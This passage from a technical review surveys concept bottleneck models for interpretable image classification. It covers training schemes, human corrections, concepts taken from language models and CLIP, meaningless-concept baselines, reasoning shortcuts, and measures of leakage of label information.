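Corrections helped less when Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer label predictor with a single weighted sum, even though the models had been about equally accurate beforehand. The difference also appeared in the independent bottleneck, where a mismatch between predicted and recorded values cannot be the cause. The grade may depend on combinations of features that a weighted sum cannot express, but Koh and colleagues did not test this, and the result remains unexplained. Most later bottlenecks use a weighted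 sum because it is easy to read, so they may be losing some of the benefit of corrections.

The procedure is more awkward for the birds because, in the sequential and joint models, f receives a logit for each concept, which is the number that the function σ turns into a probability. A probability of exactly 1 would require an infinite logit, so the program cannot just enter "yes". Koh and colleagues instead used percentiles of the logits that the model gave a concept across the training images, taking the 95th for "yes" and the 5th for "no".

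Suppose the model gives "black wings" a logit of −0.4, or a probability of 40%, and the 95th percentile for this concept is 3.1, or 96%. A person who sees black wings changes the logit to 3.1. If the concept has a weight of 0.8 in the score for "crow", that score rises by 2.8.

Koh and colleagues call this choice ad hoc, and it works poorly for rare concepts. The rarest apply to only 10 of the 200 species, or about 5% of the photographs. Even if the model ranks the photographs perfectly, the 95th percentile for such a concept is roughly the lowest logit among the birds that have it. A confident "yes" from a person then counts for less than the model's own typical "yes". The 5th percentile has the opposite problem, because it is lower than nearly all the logits for birds without the concept. Confirming the model's correct "no" can therefore still change the label scores.

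Koh and colleagues corrected bird concepts in groups, assuming that a person asked about wing colour would name the colour rather than answer a separate question about each possible colour. They chose the groups in random order, so many corrections were irrelevant to the bird in question, and accuracy rose substantially only after several groups had been corrected. The independent bottleneck benefited most. The joint model did not improve, so they trained another version in which f receives probabilities instead of logits. Corrections then worked better, but the error without corrections rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

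Both experiments probably overstate what a person would achieve. The simulated birdwatcher never makes a mistake and answers with the voted values, which reveal the species. Koh and colleagues limited this by copying values only for parts visible in the photograph, but they still describe the results as optimistic. In the knee experiment, the grade is largely a summary of the concepts, so a radiologist who supplies all ten has done most of the grading herself. The improvement after only two corrections is more encouraging, because she could check two features quickly.

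### Birds on unfamiliar backgrounds

Koh and colleagues also tested whether a bottleneck relies less on the background. They cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, giving each species its own type of background in the training set. They shuffled these pairings in the test set, so a species that had always appeared on a forest path might now appear in a coffee shop.

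The standard network misidentified 63% of the test birds. The independent and joint bottlenecks misidentified 48%, and the sequential one 50%. In the training set, forest paths appeared behind only one species, so the standard network could learn to recognize the path instead of the bird. The background was less useful to the bottlenecks because every concept belonged to at least ten species and so appeared against at least ten kinds of background.

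The background still affected the bottlenecks, whose concept error was about 7%, twice as high as on the original photographs. Joint training also lost its four-point lead over independent training on those photographs. This could be because part of the lead came from cues outside the concepts, but the experiment can't show that.

Koh and colleagues stress that the benefit depends on the choice of concepts and on what changes between training and use. If all the species with webbed feet had appeared over water in training, a concept predictor could have learned to predict webbed feet from the water, and the bottleneck would have failed like the standard network. The experiment also assigned backgrounds at random, whereas real habitats often correlate with the features that birdwatchers would choose as concepts.

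### What happens when the concepts do not suffice

The three schemes behave most differently when the concepts leave out something the label depends on. In the earlier three-species example, "hooked beak" and "black wings" identify all 40 birds of species A but cannot separate the 30 of species B from the 30 of species C.

An independent label predictor is trained on identical records for B and C, so it learns to give them equal probabilities. Even with a perfect concept predictor, the model is right for only 70% of the birds, and more photographs won't help. The developer can locate the problem by testing f on the recorded concepts of held-out images, which estimates the concept-only ceiling. The concepts or their records are at fault if the ceiling is low, and the concept predictor is at fault if the ceiling is high but the whole model still does badly.

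In sequential training, g is not trained to distinguish B from C either. But if the white throat of species B happens to affect the "black wings" score, f can learn to use the difference to tell the two species apart.

Joint training can lead g to create such a difference. Suppose g lowers the "black wings" probability from 0.99 to 0.90 for species B and leaves it at 0.99 for the others. Every bird still counts as having black wings, so concept accuracy remains perfect. The average concept loss rises by about 0.03, while the label loss can fall by up to 0.42 because f can now distinguish B from C. The change can therefore lower the total loss for any λ below about 14. A smaller difference in the score would raise the concept loss even less, although f would need larger weights to use it. The developer sees high label and concept accuracy, with no sign that "white throat" is missing from the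 list.

Espinosa Zarlenga trained bottlenecks with different numbers of concepts on the real bird photographs. As expected, the independent ones lost the most accuracy as the list of concepts got shorter. He sees this as a reason to let other information through the bottleneck. But a developer could also use the drop to check whether her list is long enough, by training an independent bottleneck even if she plans to use a joint one.

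Saralajew and colleagues measured how the label loss affects the model that computes each concept score from one small patch of the image. When the model was trained on the concepts alone, a linear classifier identified 43% of the birds from its scores. Joint training on concepts and labels raised this to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90% to 71%. Koh and colleagues found no such drop in their joint bird model, perhaps because a network that processes the whole bird can infer the voted values from the species.

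A small λ can also make the concept predictions inaccurate even when the listed concepts are sufficient to determine the label. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez drew pictures of single shapes and defined the labels by combinations of shape, colour, size and position, all of which were among the ten concepts. As they lowered λ, label accuracy stayed almost perfect while agreement with the true concepts fell to chance. The neurons still carried enough information to determine the label, but no longer encoded it as the annotated concepts. When the researchers connected the concept predictor from one training run to the label predictor from another, label accuracy also fell to chance, because each run had learned a different encoding.

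To fix this, they trained one concept predictor with five label predictors at once, hiding a random fifth of the scores from each label predictor, and penalised reliance on badly predicted concepts. This roughly doubled the accuracy of the swapped models when λ was low.

On the bird photographs with λ = 1, swapping reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. They take this as evidence that the concept predictors are reliable, but networks that inferred the voted values from the species would be just as interchangeable.

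### The baselines in 2025 and 2026

Six years later, researchers still use all three schemes, and Knab and colleagues find that none has become dominant. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compared them on MVTec AD, a set of photographs of industrial products, some with defects. Joint training did about as well as independent training, and slightly better at telling defective products from sound ones, so the paper uses joint training.

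*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) combines joint and independent training. Its loss has the usual terms for the label and the concepts, plus a third term, −log p(y|c), which also trains the label predictor f on the recorded concept values to prepare it for a user who corrects every concept. The third term could also serve as a warning, because its average on new images cannot fall below H(Y|C), the uncertainty about the label that remains once the concepts are known. If the ordinary label loss falls well below that limit, the model must be using information that the recorded concepts do not contain.

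Recent accuracy figures for the bird photographs are no higher than the original ones. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, report 70.4% for an independent bottleneck and 69.9% for a sequential one, compared with the 76% that Koh and colleagues reached with both. The joint bottleneck of Saralajew and colleagues, built on a smaller network, reached 73%, compared with 80% for Koh and colleagues' in 2020. Koh and colleagues retrained their final bird models on the validation images too, which may explain part of the difference. Accuracy for the same scheme differs by about six points between papers, more than the four points that separated the schemes in the original comparison, so one can't rank the schemes by comparing figures from different papers.

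Chen and colleagues' own model ranks the concepts by how much information each adds about the species beyond the concepts ranked before it. It then trains separate label predictors on the first 8 concepts, the first 16 and so on, up to all 112. With joint training, it identified 73.2% of the birds using all the concepts and 71.8% using only the first 32. When they did not use the label loss to train the concept predictor, accuracy with all the concepts was 73.8%, so joint training brought no advantage here. A "label-free" bottleneck, which needs no human concept annotations, had the highest accuracy in their comparison, at 74.1%.

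## Building a concept bottleneck without concept annotations

Most image datasets have class labels but no record of which concepts each image shows. A developer who cannot afford to annotate her images can borrow concepts from another dataset, ask a language model for a list, or look for features in a pretrained network. She usually starts with a pretrained network, called the backbone, and keeps its weights fixed. She removes the last layer and feeds the activations below it, called the embedding, into a new concept predictor.

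### Borrowing concepts from other images

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, turn an auditor's concept probes into a bottleneck. For each concept, they take 50 pictures that show it and 50 that don't, from any collection with suitable annotations, and fit a linear probe to the embeddings. The probe's weights form a concept vector c. An image with embedding z then gets the concept score

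s = (z · c) / ‖c‖²,

which measures how far the embedding extends in the concept's direction. If z is (2, 1) and c is (1, 1), the score is 3/2. Finally, they fit a label predictor to these scores, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. Only this last step uses images from the task itself, and it needs only their labels.

With eight concepts from an annotated collection of skin images, the bottleneck ranked a random malignant lesion above a random benign one 94.7% of the time, compared with 96.3% for the backbone. On a second skin collection, the bottleneck scored 73.6% and the backbone 82.1%. That drop of more than eight points is substantial, although Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe the bottleneck as matching the backbone on both collections.

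Borrowed pictures may also look so different from the task's images that the concept vectors no longer work. Schmalwasser and colleagues propose a test for this that needs no concept annotations for the task. They train a classifier to tell the borrowed pictures from the task's images by their embeddings, and compute 2(1 − 2ε) from its error rate ε. The result is 0 if the classifier does no better than chance and 2 if it never makes a mistake. In their experiments with four sets of artificial images, the correlation between this number and the concept predictors' errors was above 0.9.

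When the backbone is CLIP, the developer does not need example pictures. CLIP embeds text and images in the same space, so the embedding of the word "stripes" can serve as the concept vector. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took their concept names from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts such as "cats have whiskers". They warn that CLIP is less reliable for specialised concepts such as "blue-whitish veil", a sign of melanoma.

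### Asking a language model for concepts

In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) instead use CLIP to annotate the training images, so the backbone can be any network. They first ask the language model GPT-3 for the most important features of each class, the things commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They then delete concepts that are longer than 30 characters, that nearly repeat a class label or another concept, or that match no training image well according to CLIP.

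CLIP next gives every training image a similarity score for each remaining concept name. A linear layer on top of the backbone learns to reproduce the pattern of these scores across the images. The training objective standardises the CLIP scores and the layer's outputs, cubes them and maximises their cosine similarity, so the images that match a concept best count the most. The developer drops any concept whose similarity on held-out images stays below 0.45, then fits a sparse label predictor with 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

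Oikarinen and colleagues built the first concept bottleneck for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The bottleneck has 4,505 concepts. Training on any of their five image collections took at most 20 hours on one graphics processor. These collections include CIFAR-100, which has small pictures of 100 kinds of things, and Places365, which has 365 kinds of scenes. The table shows the percentage of images each model classified correctly. The "sparse backbone" has no concept layer, but its last layer is also limited to 25 to 35 weights per class.

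| Images | Backbone | Sparse backbone | Post-hoc, annotated concepts | Post-hoc, CLIP text | Label-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.8 | 83.0 | 77.7 | 83.3 | 86.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.1 | 58.3 | 52.0 | 60.0 | 65.1 |
| CUB birds | 76.7 | 76.0 | – | – | 74.3 |
| Places365 | 48.6 | 38.5 | – | – | 43.7 |
| ImageNet | 76.1 | 74.4 | – | – | 72.0 |

The label-free models score two to five points below the backbone. They beat the sparse backbone on three of the collections, so some of the gap may come from the limit on the label predictor's weights rather than from the concepts.

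The table omits the post-hoc result for birds because the two papers report different accuracies for the backbone. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report 58.8% for the bottleneck and 61.2% for the backbone, while Oikarinen and colleagues measured 76.7% for what appears to be the same published network. If Yuksekgonul and colleagues prepared their images differently, this may have lowered both of their figures.

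### Finding features first and naming them afterwards

A language model's list may include concepts that the backbone never learned. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, therefore start with the backbone and look for names last. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that converts CLIP's embedding into a much longer list of activations, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the embedding from that list. For an embedding a, with activations u and reconstruction â, the training loss is

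‖â − a‖² + λ Σ|u_j|.

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second rewards using few units. Each unit contributes a fixed vector to the reconstruction. To name the unit, Rao and colleagues compare this vector with CLIP's embeddings of the 20,000 most common English words and choose the closest word. They train the autoencoder once on a large general collection, then fit a separate label predictor for each of four tasks.

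The unit named "asleep" responded most strongly to sleeping animals of various species. In a user study, people found the images for the autoencoder's units more consistent than those for CLIP's own neurons, but consistency fell as the match between a unit's vector and its word got worse. Each unit is named after the closest word in the vocabulary, so even a unit that responds to nothing recognisable gets a name. A vocabulary of single words also can't name concepts that need a phrase, such as "hooked beak".

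Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, discover concepts by factorising a table of the backbone's activations into non-negative parts. Their bottleneck was less accurate than its backbone on ImageNet (79.0% against 80.9%), the birds (74.6% against 76.7%) and Places365 (50.9% against 53.7%).

Schrodi and colleagues subtract a learned threshold from each concept score and set negative results to zero, which limits how many concepts affect the prediction for any one image. On ImageNet, their model used an average of 21 of its 3,000 concepts per photograph, while a label-free bottleneck used 4,238 of 4,521. The label-free model uses so many because, although it has few weights for each class, different classes use different concepts and it scores every class for every photograph. On the bird images, Schrodi and colleagues' model still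 used 81 of its 200 concepts, which is a lot for a person to read.

### Whether longer lists make the concepts sufficient

Whether the label-free concept list for ImageNet is sufficient depends on the true values of its concepts, which nobody has recorded. Its length, about 40 times that of the usual CUB list, does not show that it leaves little out. The developer cannot estimate the concept-only ceiling unless people annotate at least a sample of her images. The accuracy of a label predictor that uses machine scores cannot replace that estimate, because those scores can contain information that the true values lack.

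Some of the entries are also useless. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, by Debole, Passerini and colleagues, quotes "a Mohs hardness of 10", "a trackpad or mouse" and "loud, rasping voice" from published lists of bird concepts that had already been filtered. The filters can also remove useful concepts. If CLIP cannot recognise a blue-whitish veil, the label-free procedure is likely to delete that concept no matter how important it is to a dermatologist, and adding more concepts to the list won't restore it.

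Debole and colleagues also ran an experiment that separates the length of a concept list from its sufficiency. They gave label-free and similar bottlenecks the usual 112 bird concepts, whose majority-vote values determine the species. The label-free model predicted species with an F1 score of 0.68, whereas its original version, which used a longer list, had an accuracy of about 74%. F1 and accuracy are different measures, but other methods also did worse than in their original papers. Because the short list was already sufficient in this sense, the advantage of a longer list must come from something else. Debole and colleagues suspect that more concept scores preserve more information about the label, even if the concepts are meaningless.

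### Why meaningless concepts can give accurate labels

Suppose an embedding consists of two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and the backbone's score for "crow" is 2z₁ + z₂. A developer adds two arbitrary concepts and names them after terms from Roman law:

"magistrate" = z₁ + 2z₂ and "mancipatio" = 3z₁ − z₂.

A label predictor can now reproduce the backbone's exact crow score, 2z₁ + z₂, by computing (5 × "magistrate" + 3 × "mancipatio") / 7, but the resulting explanation for the score is that the bird looks like a magistrate.

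The same thing happens in larger networks. Let the embedding z have d numbers and let the k concept scores be s = Wz, where each row of W is one concept's direction. If the rows span the whole d-dimensional space, which requires k to be at least d, then some matrix W⁺ satisfies W⁺W = I. Any linear classifier w · z + b on the embedding then equals (wW⁺) · s + b, a linear classifier on the concept scores, whatever the concepts are named.

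Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved what happens with fewer concepts. If the directions are random and k is below d, the expected squared error in reproducing a score w · z + b is at most

λ(1 − k/d)‖w‖²,

where λ is the embedding's largest variance in any direction. Half as many concepts as dimensions therefore halve the bound. Accuracy may hold up even better, because a label changes only when a rival class gets a higher score. Fewer than d random directions can even be enough for an exact match if, as Schmalwasser and colleagues assume from earlier findings, the embedding varies in far fewer than d independent ways.

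The accuracy gaps therefore don't measure how much the named concepts leave out. The label-free model for ImageNet has 4,505 concepts, while its backbone's embedding has 2,048 dimensions. If the concept directions span the embedding, the concept scores contain everything the backbone's last layer used, so the four-point gap must come from the sparse label predictor or its training. In the post-hoc model for CIFAR-100, 170 annotated concepts describe an embedding of 1,024 dimensions, so some information may be missing.

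Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested lists of meaningless concepts on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. One list had 2,500 random strings of letters, such as "ukwnyhilecetox", and another came from the Wikipedia page on Roman law. With either list, a linear bottleneck was more than 85% accurate. A comparable model with concepts from GPT-3 reached 88.0%, and a linear classifier fitted directly to the embedding reached 91.3%.

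Their remedy is to put a hidden layer with a non-linear function into the concept predictor, so that a linear label predictor cannot undo it. This lowered accuracy to 82.3% with the GPT-3 concepts. They recovered some of the loss, reaching 85.5%, by training the label predictor to imitate the classifier fitted directly to the embedding. The same kind of model did about 25 points worse with random strings.

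The model is more sensitive to the concept list with the non-linear layer, and Tapli and colleagues conclude that the layer makes the predictions genuinely depend on the concepts. But random strings still give an accuracy of about 60%, far above the 1% expected from guessing, so the scores must carry a lot of information unrelated to their names.

They also propose a check that a developer can run before training. For each image, an image-text model scores all the concepts, and the developer converts the 100 highest scores into probabilities and computes their entropy. A low entropy means a few concepts stand out. The maximum is about 4.61 with natural logarithms. On ImageNet100, with SAIL as the image-text model, the entropy was 3.66 for the GPT-3 concepts, 4.50 for Roman law and 4.57 for random strings.

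With CLIP, however, the GPT-3 concepts and the Roman law concepts were practically tied at 4.479 and 4.480. The Roman law concepts scored better than the human-chosen attributes on the birds, at 4.422 against 4.456, and they also scored better on Places365. The check is therefore a poor guide for label-free bottlenecks that use CLIP.

### Limiting the concepts for each label

A label predictor needs many concept scores to reconstruct the embedding, so Srivastava and colleagues compare bottlenecks at a fixed "number of effective concepts" (NEC), the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight for each class. They recommend an NEC of 5, so that a person can read the whole explanation.

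Showing only the five largest weights of a bigger model is not equivalent, because the omitted weights can also decide the answer. In one label-free bottleneck, deleting all but the five largest weights for each bird species changed 49% of the predictions.

VLG-CBM gets its concept annotations from Grounding DINO, a detector that takes a phrase and draws boxes around matching parts of an image. A concept counts as present if the detector draws a box with a confidence above 0.15. The concept predictor is trained on these labels and on crops of some of the boxed regions. The table gives accuracy in percent at an NEC of 5 and includes a bottleneck with random directions.

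| Images and backbone | Random | Label-free | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.6 | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| Birds, CLIP | 25.4 | 31.4 | 60.4 |
| Birds, ResNet-18 | 68.9 | 53.5 | 75.8 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.5 | 60.3 | 73.2 |

With NEC limited to five, random directions did much worse than VLG-CBM in most cases, which supports the idea behind the measure. The exception is ResNet-18 on the birds, where random directions beat the label-free concepts by 15 points. This backbone had already learned to recognise the same 200 species, so its embedding probably groups the birds by species. The label predictor could then use, for each species, whichever of the 512 random directions happened to separate it best. A low NEC therefore makes meaningless concepts less useful without ruling them out.

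VLG-CBM's own accuracy may also come partly from how it annotates concepts. For each training image, Srivastava and colleagues use the detector to look only for the concepts that the language model listed for that image's true label. If "forked tail" is listed for just one species, the annotations can never mark a forked tail on any other species, even when one is visible in the photograph. The annotations therefore partly encode the species, much as CUB's majority vote does.

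VLG-CBM's bottleneck was no more accurate than its backbone when CUB birds were placed against backgrounds from Places365. Both identified 69.8% of the birds. Koh and colleagues' bottlenecks were more accurate than an ordinary network in a similar test, but their whole concept predictor was trained on annotated concepts. VLG-CBM leaves the backbone unchanged, so the bottleneck can inherit any reliance on the background already present in the embedding.

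### Comparing machine annotations with human ones

Debole and colleagues compared machine annotations with existing ones on three image collections. Shapes3D contains computer-drawn scenes with 42 concepts, and the task is to decide whether the object is a red pill. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to predict the recorded gender from 39 concepts such as "eyeglasses". CUB contains images of birds with 112 concepts.

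Debole and colleagues measured precision, the share of recorded concepts that were really present, and recall, the share of present concepts that the model recorded. On the birds, Grounding DINO reached 97% precision and 90% recall. On the faces, the best annotator was LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, with 69% precision and 67% recall. On the drawn shapes, CLIP had the highest precision, at only 32%, with 30% recall. Debole and colleagues suggest that these scores are low because artificial scenes differ too much from the photographs the models were trained on.

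The bird figures may be too optimistic. When Srivastava and colleagues tested the same detector on CUB, they found 97% recall but only 72% precision. The LLaVA results have another problem, because Debole and colleagues include the image's label in the prompt before asking about a concept. For a face, this reveals the gender that the bottleneck must later predict.

The predicted labels were often accurate even when the concept annotations were poor. Although CLIP's annotations were mostly wrong, the label-free bottleneck recognised red pills with an F1 score of 0.96, compared with 0.99 for a bottleneck trained on the true concepts. On the faces, it scored 0.99, compared with 0.95 for the bottleneck trained on human annotations.

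Debole and colleagues also used the AUC to measure how well the concept scores ranked pictures with a concept above pictures without it. Random scores should give an AUC of 0.5. On the faces, the average was 0.75 for the bottleneck with human annotations and 0.41 for the label-free one. On the birds, the figures were 0.91 and 0.25, while VLG-CBM reached 0.79. Debole and colleagues attribute the low values to poor annotations. But random annotation errors would pull the average towards 0.5, not far below it. Either many concept scores were systematically reversed or something is wrong with the measurement, so the exact values are weak evidence.

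The type of annotation error matters as well as the number. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that a linear concept predictor can still learn the right concept from wrong annotations if the errors are unrelated to the embedding. This requires the average of (c̃ − c) × z_j to be zero for every activation z_j, where c̃ is the machine's annotation and c is the true value. Random mistakes cancel out. But if an annotator records "boat" whenever there is water, its mistakes correlate with activations that respond to water, and the concept predictor learns to detect water.

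They tested this on drawings of single objects with 36 possible labels. As before, they compared a fitted label predictor with the correct fixed rule.

| Source of concept annotations | Concept accuracy | Labels, fitted predictor | Labels, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values, 25% randomly wrong | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

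The model trained with random errors in a quarter of its annotations still learned the concepts almost perfectly. Grounding DINO's annotations led to much higher concept accuracy than CLIP's, but the correct rule then did barely better than guessing. Grounding DINO rarely found the concepts in these drawings, and because any one colour or shape is absent from most of them, a model can get a high concept accuracy by predicting "absent" nearly every time.

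Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest ranking annotators by how strongly their errors correlate with the activations. By this criterion, Grounding DINO ranks first of the three by a small margin, even though it did by far the worst under the correct rule. The correlation may explain why errors persist, but a developer also needs to know how large the errors are, which requires some true concept values.

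### Right labels from concepts with the wrong meaning

A sufficient list of concepts and a correct rule do not guarantee that each neuron detects the concept it is named after. Suppose the rule is that a bird is a duck if it has webbed feet and a flat bill. A network trained only to get the label right could use its "webbed feet" neuron to detect flat bills and its "flat bill" neuron to detect webbed feet. Because the rule requires both, the swap never changes the label.

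*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) analyses such "reasoning shortcuts" in neuro-symbolic systems, which detect concepts with a neural network and derive the label with logical rules. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato and Teso, 2023) connects these shortcuts to the optima of the training loss. In the duck example, the swapped concepts fit the labels as well as the intended ones, so more training on the same kind of data does not favour the intended concepts.

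*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces the problem to symmetries in the rules. In its example, a network must learn four digits from addition constraints, and it can satisfy them all while swapping 1 and 2. This can happen if, for instance, 1 and 2 appear only together, since 1 + 2 and 2 + 1 have the same sum. The mistake would show on a new addition such as 1 + 3, which the network would read as 2 + 3.

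Concepts can drift from their intended meanings even more freely when the label predictor is fitted than when it is a fixed rule, because a fitted predictor can adapt to almost any consistent change in those meanings. In Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez's jointly trained models, for example, the concept neurons stopped matching the annotations while the labels stayed accurate. Post-hoc and label-free methods avoid one cause of this drift, since they train the concept predictor before the label predictor and without the label loss. But if CLIP's scores for "webbed feet" actually track flat bills, the label predictor will still use them.

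Annotating concepts for some of the images can help, as can adding tasks that treat the concepts differently, such as one that depends on webbed feet alone. Marconato and Teso discuss the limits of concept annotations and of training the network to reconstruct its input from the concepts. Marconato and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are difficult to deal with. In the duck example, one photograph of a gull, which has webbed feet and a pointed bill, would reveal the swap, but only to someone who checked the concept scores, because the label would still be "not a duck".

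## Detecting label information hidden in concept scores

A concept score can be on the correct side of 0.5 for every image and still carry information about the label beyond whether the concept is present. In the three-species example, "hooked beak" and "black wings" give a concept-only ceiling of 70%. Suppose the concept predictor scores "hooked beak" at 0.9 for every bird of species A, 0.1 for every B and 0.3 for every C. Only the A birds have hooked beaks, so every prediction is correct at a threshold of 0.5. But each species has its own score, so a label predictor can tell all three apart from that score alone.

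A label predictor that computes only weighted sums can recover the species from the "hooked beak" score, s. Suppose it gives species A a score of 30s − 14, species C a score of 10s − 2 and species B a constant 0, and predicts the species with the highest score. A C bird has s = 0.3, so the scores for A, C and B are −5, 1 and 0, and the model predicts C. For a B bird, with s = 0.1, they are −11, −1 and 0, and for an A bird, with s = 0.9, they are 13, 7 and 0. The model classifies every bird correctly, so its accuracy is 30 percentage points above the ceiling.

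If we replace the scores with the true concept values, B and C birds both get s = 0, and the label scores become −14, −2 and 0. The model then classifies all 60 as B, and accuracy drops to 70%. The extra 30 points came entirely from the difference between 0.1 and 0.3, which has nothing to do with whether the beak is hooked. A birdwatcher who reads the explanation would think the model predicted C because the beak looked a little hooked, when the real cue may have been the throat.

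*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti et al., 2025) describes a more serious case. A model recommends cancer treatments using concepts that pathologists read from a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of those concepts covers. If the model's tumour-grade score also encodes information about the spread, a doctor who corrects the grade overwrites that information, and the recommendation changes for a reason unrelated to the grade.

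### How the extra information gets into a score

Joint training can create leakage because the label loss rewards any difference in the scores that helps to predict the label. But leakage also occurs when the concept predictor never sees a label. *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) shows why with points on a plane. The points form four clusters, centred at heights −2, −1, 1 and 2, and the concept is present in the upper two. The label is "yes" for the clusters at −1 and 2 and "no" for the others, so knowing whether the concept is present doesn't help to predict the label.

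The concept predictor learns a boundary at about height 0, and its score rises with a point's distance above that boundary. The four clusters therefore get different ranges of scores, and a label predictor can learn which ranges go with "yes". The label predictor was right for 86% of the points, but its accuracy fell to 50% when Lockhart and colleagues rounded each score to 0 or 1.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found the same effect in images of handwritten digits. The model had to tell odd digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". They removed every four and five from the data, so both concepts were absent from every image and could not predict the label better than chance (50%). They trained the concept predictor first, without the label, and then fitted a label predictor to its scores,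 which reached 69% accuracy. The "is a four" score was correlated (−0.72) with the main direction in which the images vary, and that direction alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy.

Mahinpei and colleagues also tested joint training with an insufficient concept set. Each example came from three random numbers, the three concepts recorded whether each number was positive, and the label was "yes" if at least two were. The model got only two of the concepts. These determine the label when they agree, which happens half the time; otherwise, the label depends on the third number. The best possible accuracy from these two concepts is therefore 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 50% = 75%. (Mahinpei and colleagues put it at about 83%, but a network they trained on the two true concept values reached 75%.) The jointly trained bottleneck exceeded 90% accuracy whenever the weight λ on the concept loss was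 0.1 or less.

The scores for the two listed concepts also contained information about the third. Either score alone predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, although the three concepts are independent and the AUC should have been 0.5. Even when the model had all three concepts, each score still predicted the other two with AUCs of about 0.65. A sufficient list of concepts therefore reduces leakage but does not prevent it.

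The amount of label information that concept scores carry also depends on technical choices, such as the range of the scores. In a third experiment, a label predictor was 74.5% accurate when given the true values of three concepts, 95.9% accurate when given the concept predictor's raw outputs, and 89.5% accurate when given the same outputs squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. The concepts were identical in the last two cases, so a bottleneck's label accuracy is poor evidence of how relevant its concepts are to the label.

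### Where concept predictors look

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues drew a saliency map for each concept to check whether concept predictors use the right part of the image. According to Sinha and Zhang's *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025), the maps highlighted the background as well as the place where the concept appears. The survey also reports that Raman and others later masked the part of the image that contains a concept and found that bottlenecks still gave the concept a definite value.

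These results make leakage more likely but don't measure it. A "wing colour" score that responds to the whole photograph can reflect other cues to the species. But a score may depend on the wrong part of the bird and still carry nothing beyond the concept's value, for example if a black tail is predicted from a black head. Even a score that depends only on the beak may leak, if the beaks of B and C differ in some way that nobody has named.

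### Definitions and measures

For concept i, let Cᵢ be the true value and Ĉᵢ the predicted score. Task leakage occurs when

I(Ĉᵢ;Y) > I(Cᵢ;Y),

so the score tells one more about the label than the true value would. In the three-species example, the true value of "hooked beak" carries 0.97 bits about the species and its score carries all 1.57. Inter-concept leakage occurs when

I(Ĉᵢ;Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ),

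so the score for one concept tells one more about another concept than its true value would. If species B is the only one with a white throat, the true beak value carries 0.28 bits about the throat, and the beak score carries the full 0.88.

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) defines task leakage differently, as I(Y;X|C) > 0. This condition means the concept set is insufficient, which makes leakage possible, but it would hold even for a model that does not leak.

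Parisini and colleagues turn the two inequalities into scores between 0 and 1. Their concepts-task leakage score is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ;Y) − I(Cᵢ;Y)] / H(Y)),

averaged over the concepts. For "hooked beak" it would be 0.6/1.57, or 0.38. Their interconcept leakage score, ICL, is the average over pairs of concepts of

max(0, I(Ĉᵢ;Ĉⱼ)/√(H(Ĉᵢ)H(Ĉⱼ)) − I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ)/√(H(Cᵢ)H(Cⱼ))).

It compares two predicted scores, whereas the inequality above compares a score with a true value. A nearest-neighbour method estimates the mutual information. The score carries a lot of information about the label if images with similar scores nearly always share a label, and little if their labels are mixed.

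CTL and ICL can reveal leakage that accuracy does not. On a collection of computer-drawn shapes, Parisini and colleagues trained one model with λ = 0.1 and another with λ = 0.01. Both predicted every concept and every label correctly. When given the true concept values, the first model still got every label right, but the second model's accuracy was 67 points lower than that of a label predictor trained on those values. CTL and ICL were higher for the second model, which leaked even though the concepts in this task are sufficient to predict the label.

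Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and this kind of shortfall ranged from 0.49, on photographs of skin lesions, to 0.84. The correlation was slightly weaker for ICL on most of them. It was weaker still for an older measure, which involves training a small network to predict each concept from every other concept's score. That measure was also clearly positive for models with binary concepts and separately trained parts, where Parisini and colleagues expect no leakage.

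They then removed a large share of the concepts from five of the datasets, which lowered the accuracy obtainable from the true concept values from about 100% to between 66% and 84%. Leakage increased in 14 of 15 comparisons. It also increased in 7 of 9 comparisons when the label depended on the concepts in a way a weighted sum could not express. The usual linear label predictor may therefore encourage leakage.

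Makonnen and colleagues, in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, instead measure all the concepts together:

I(Y;Ĉ|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|Ĉ,C).

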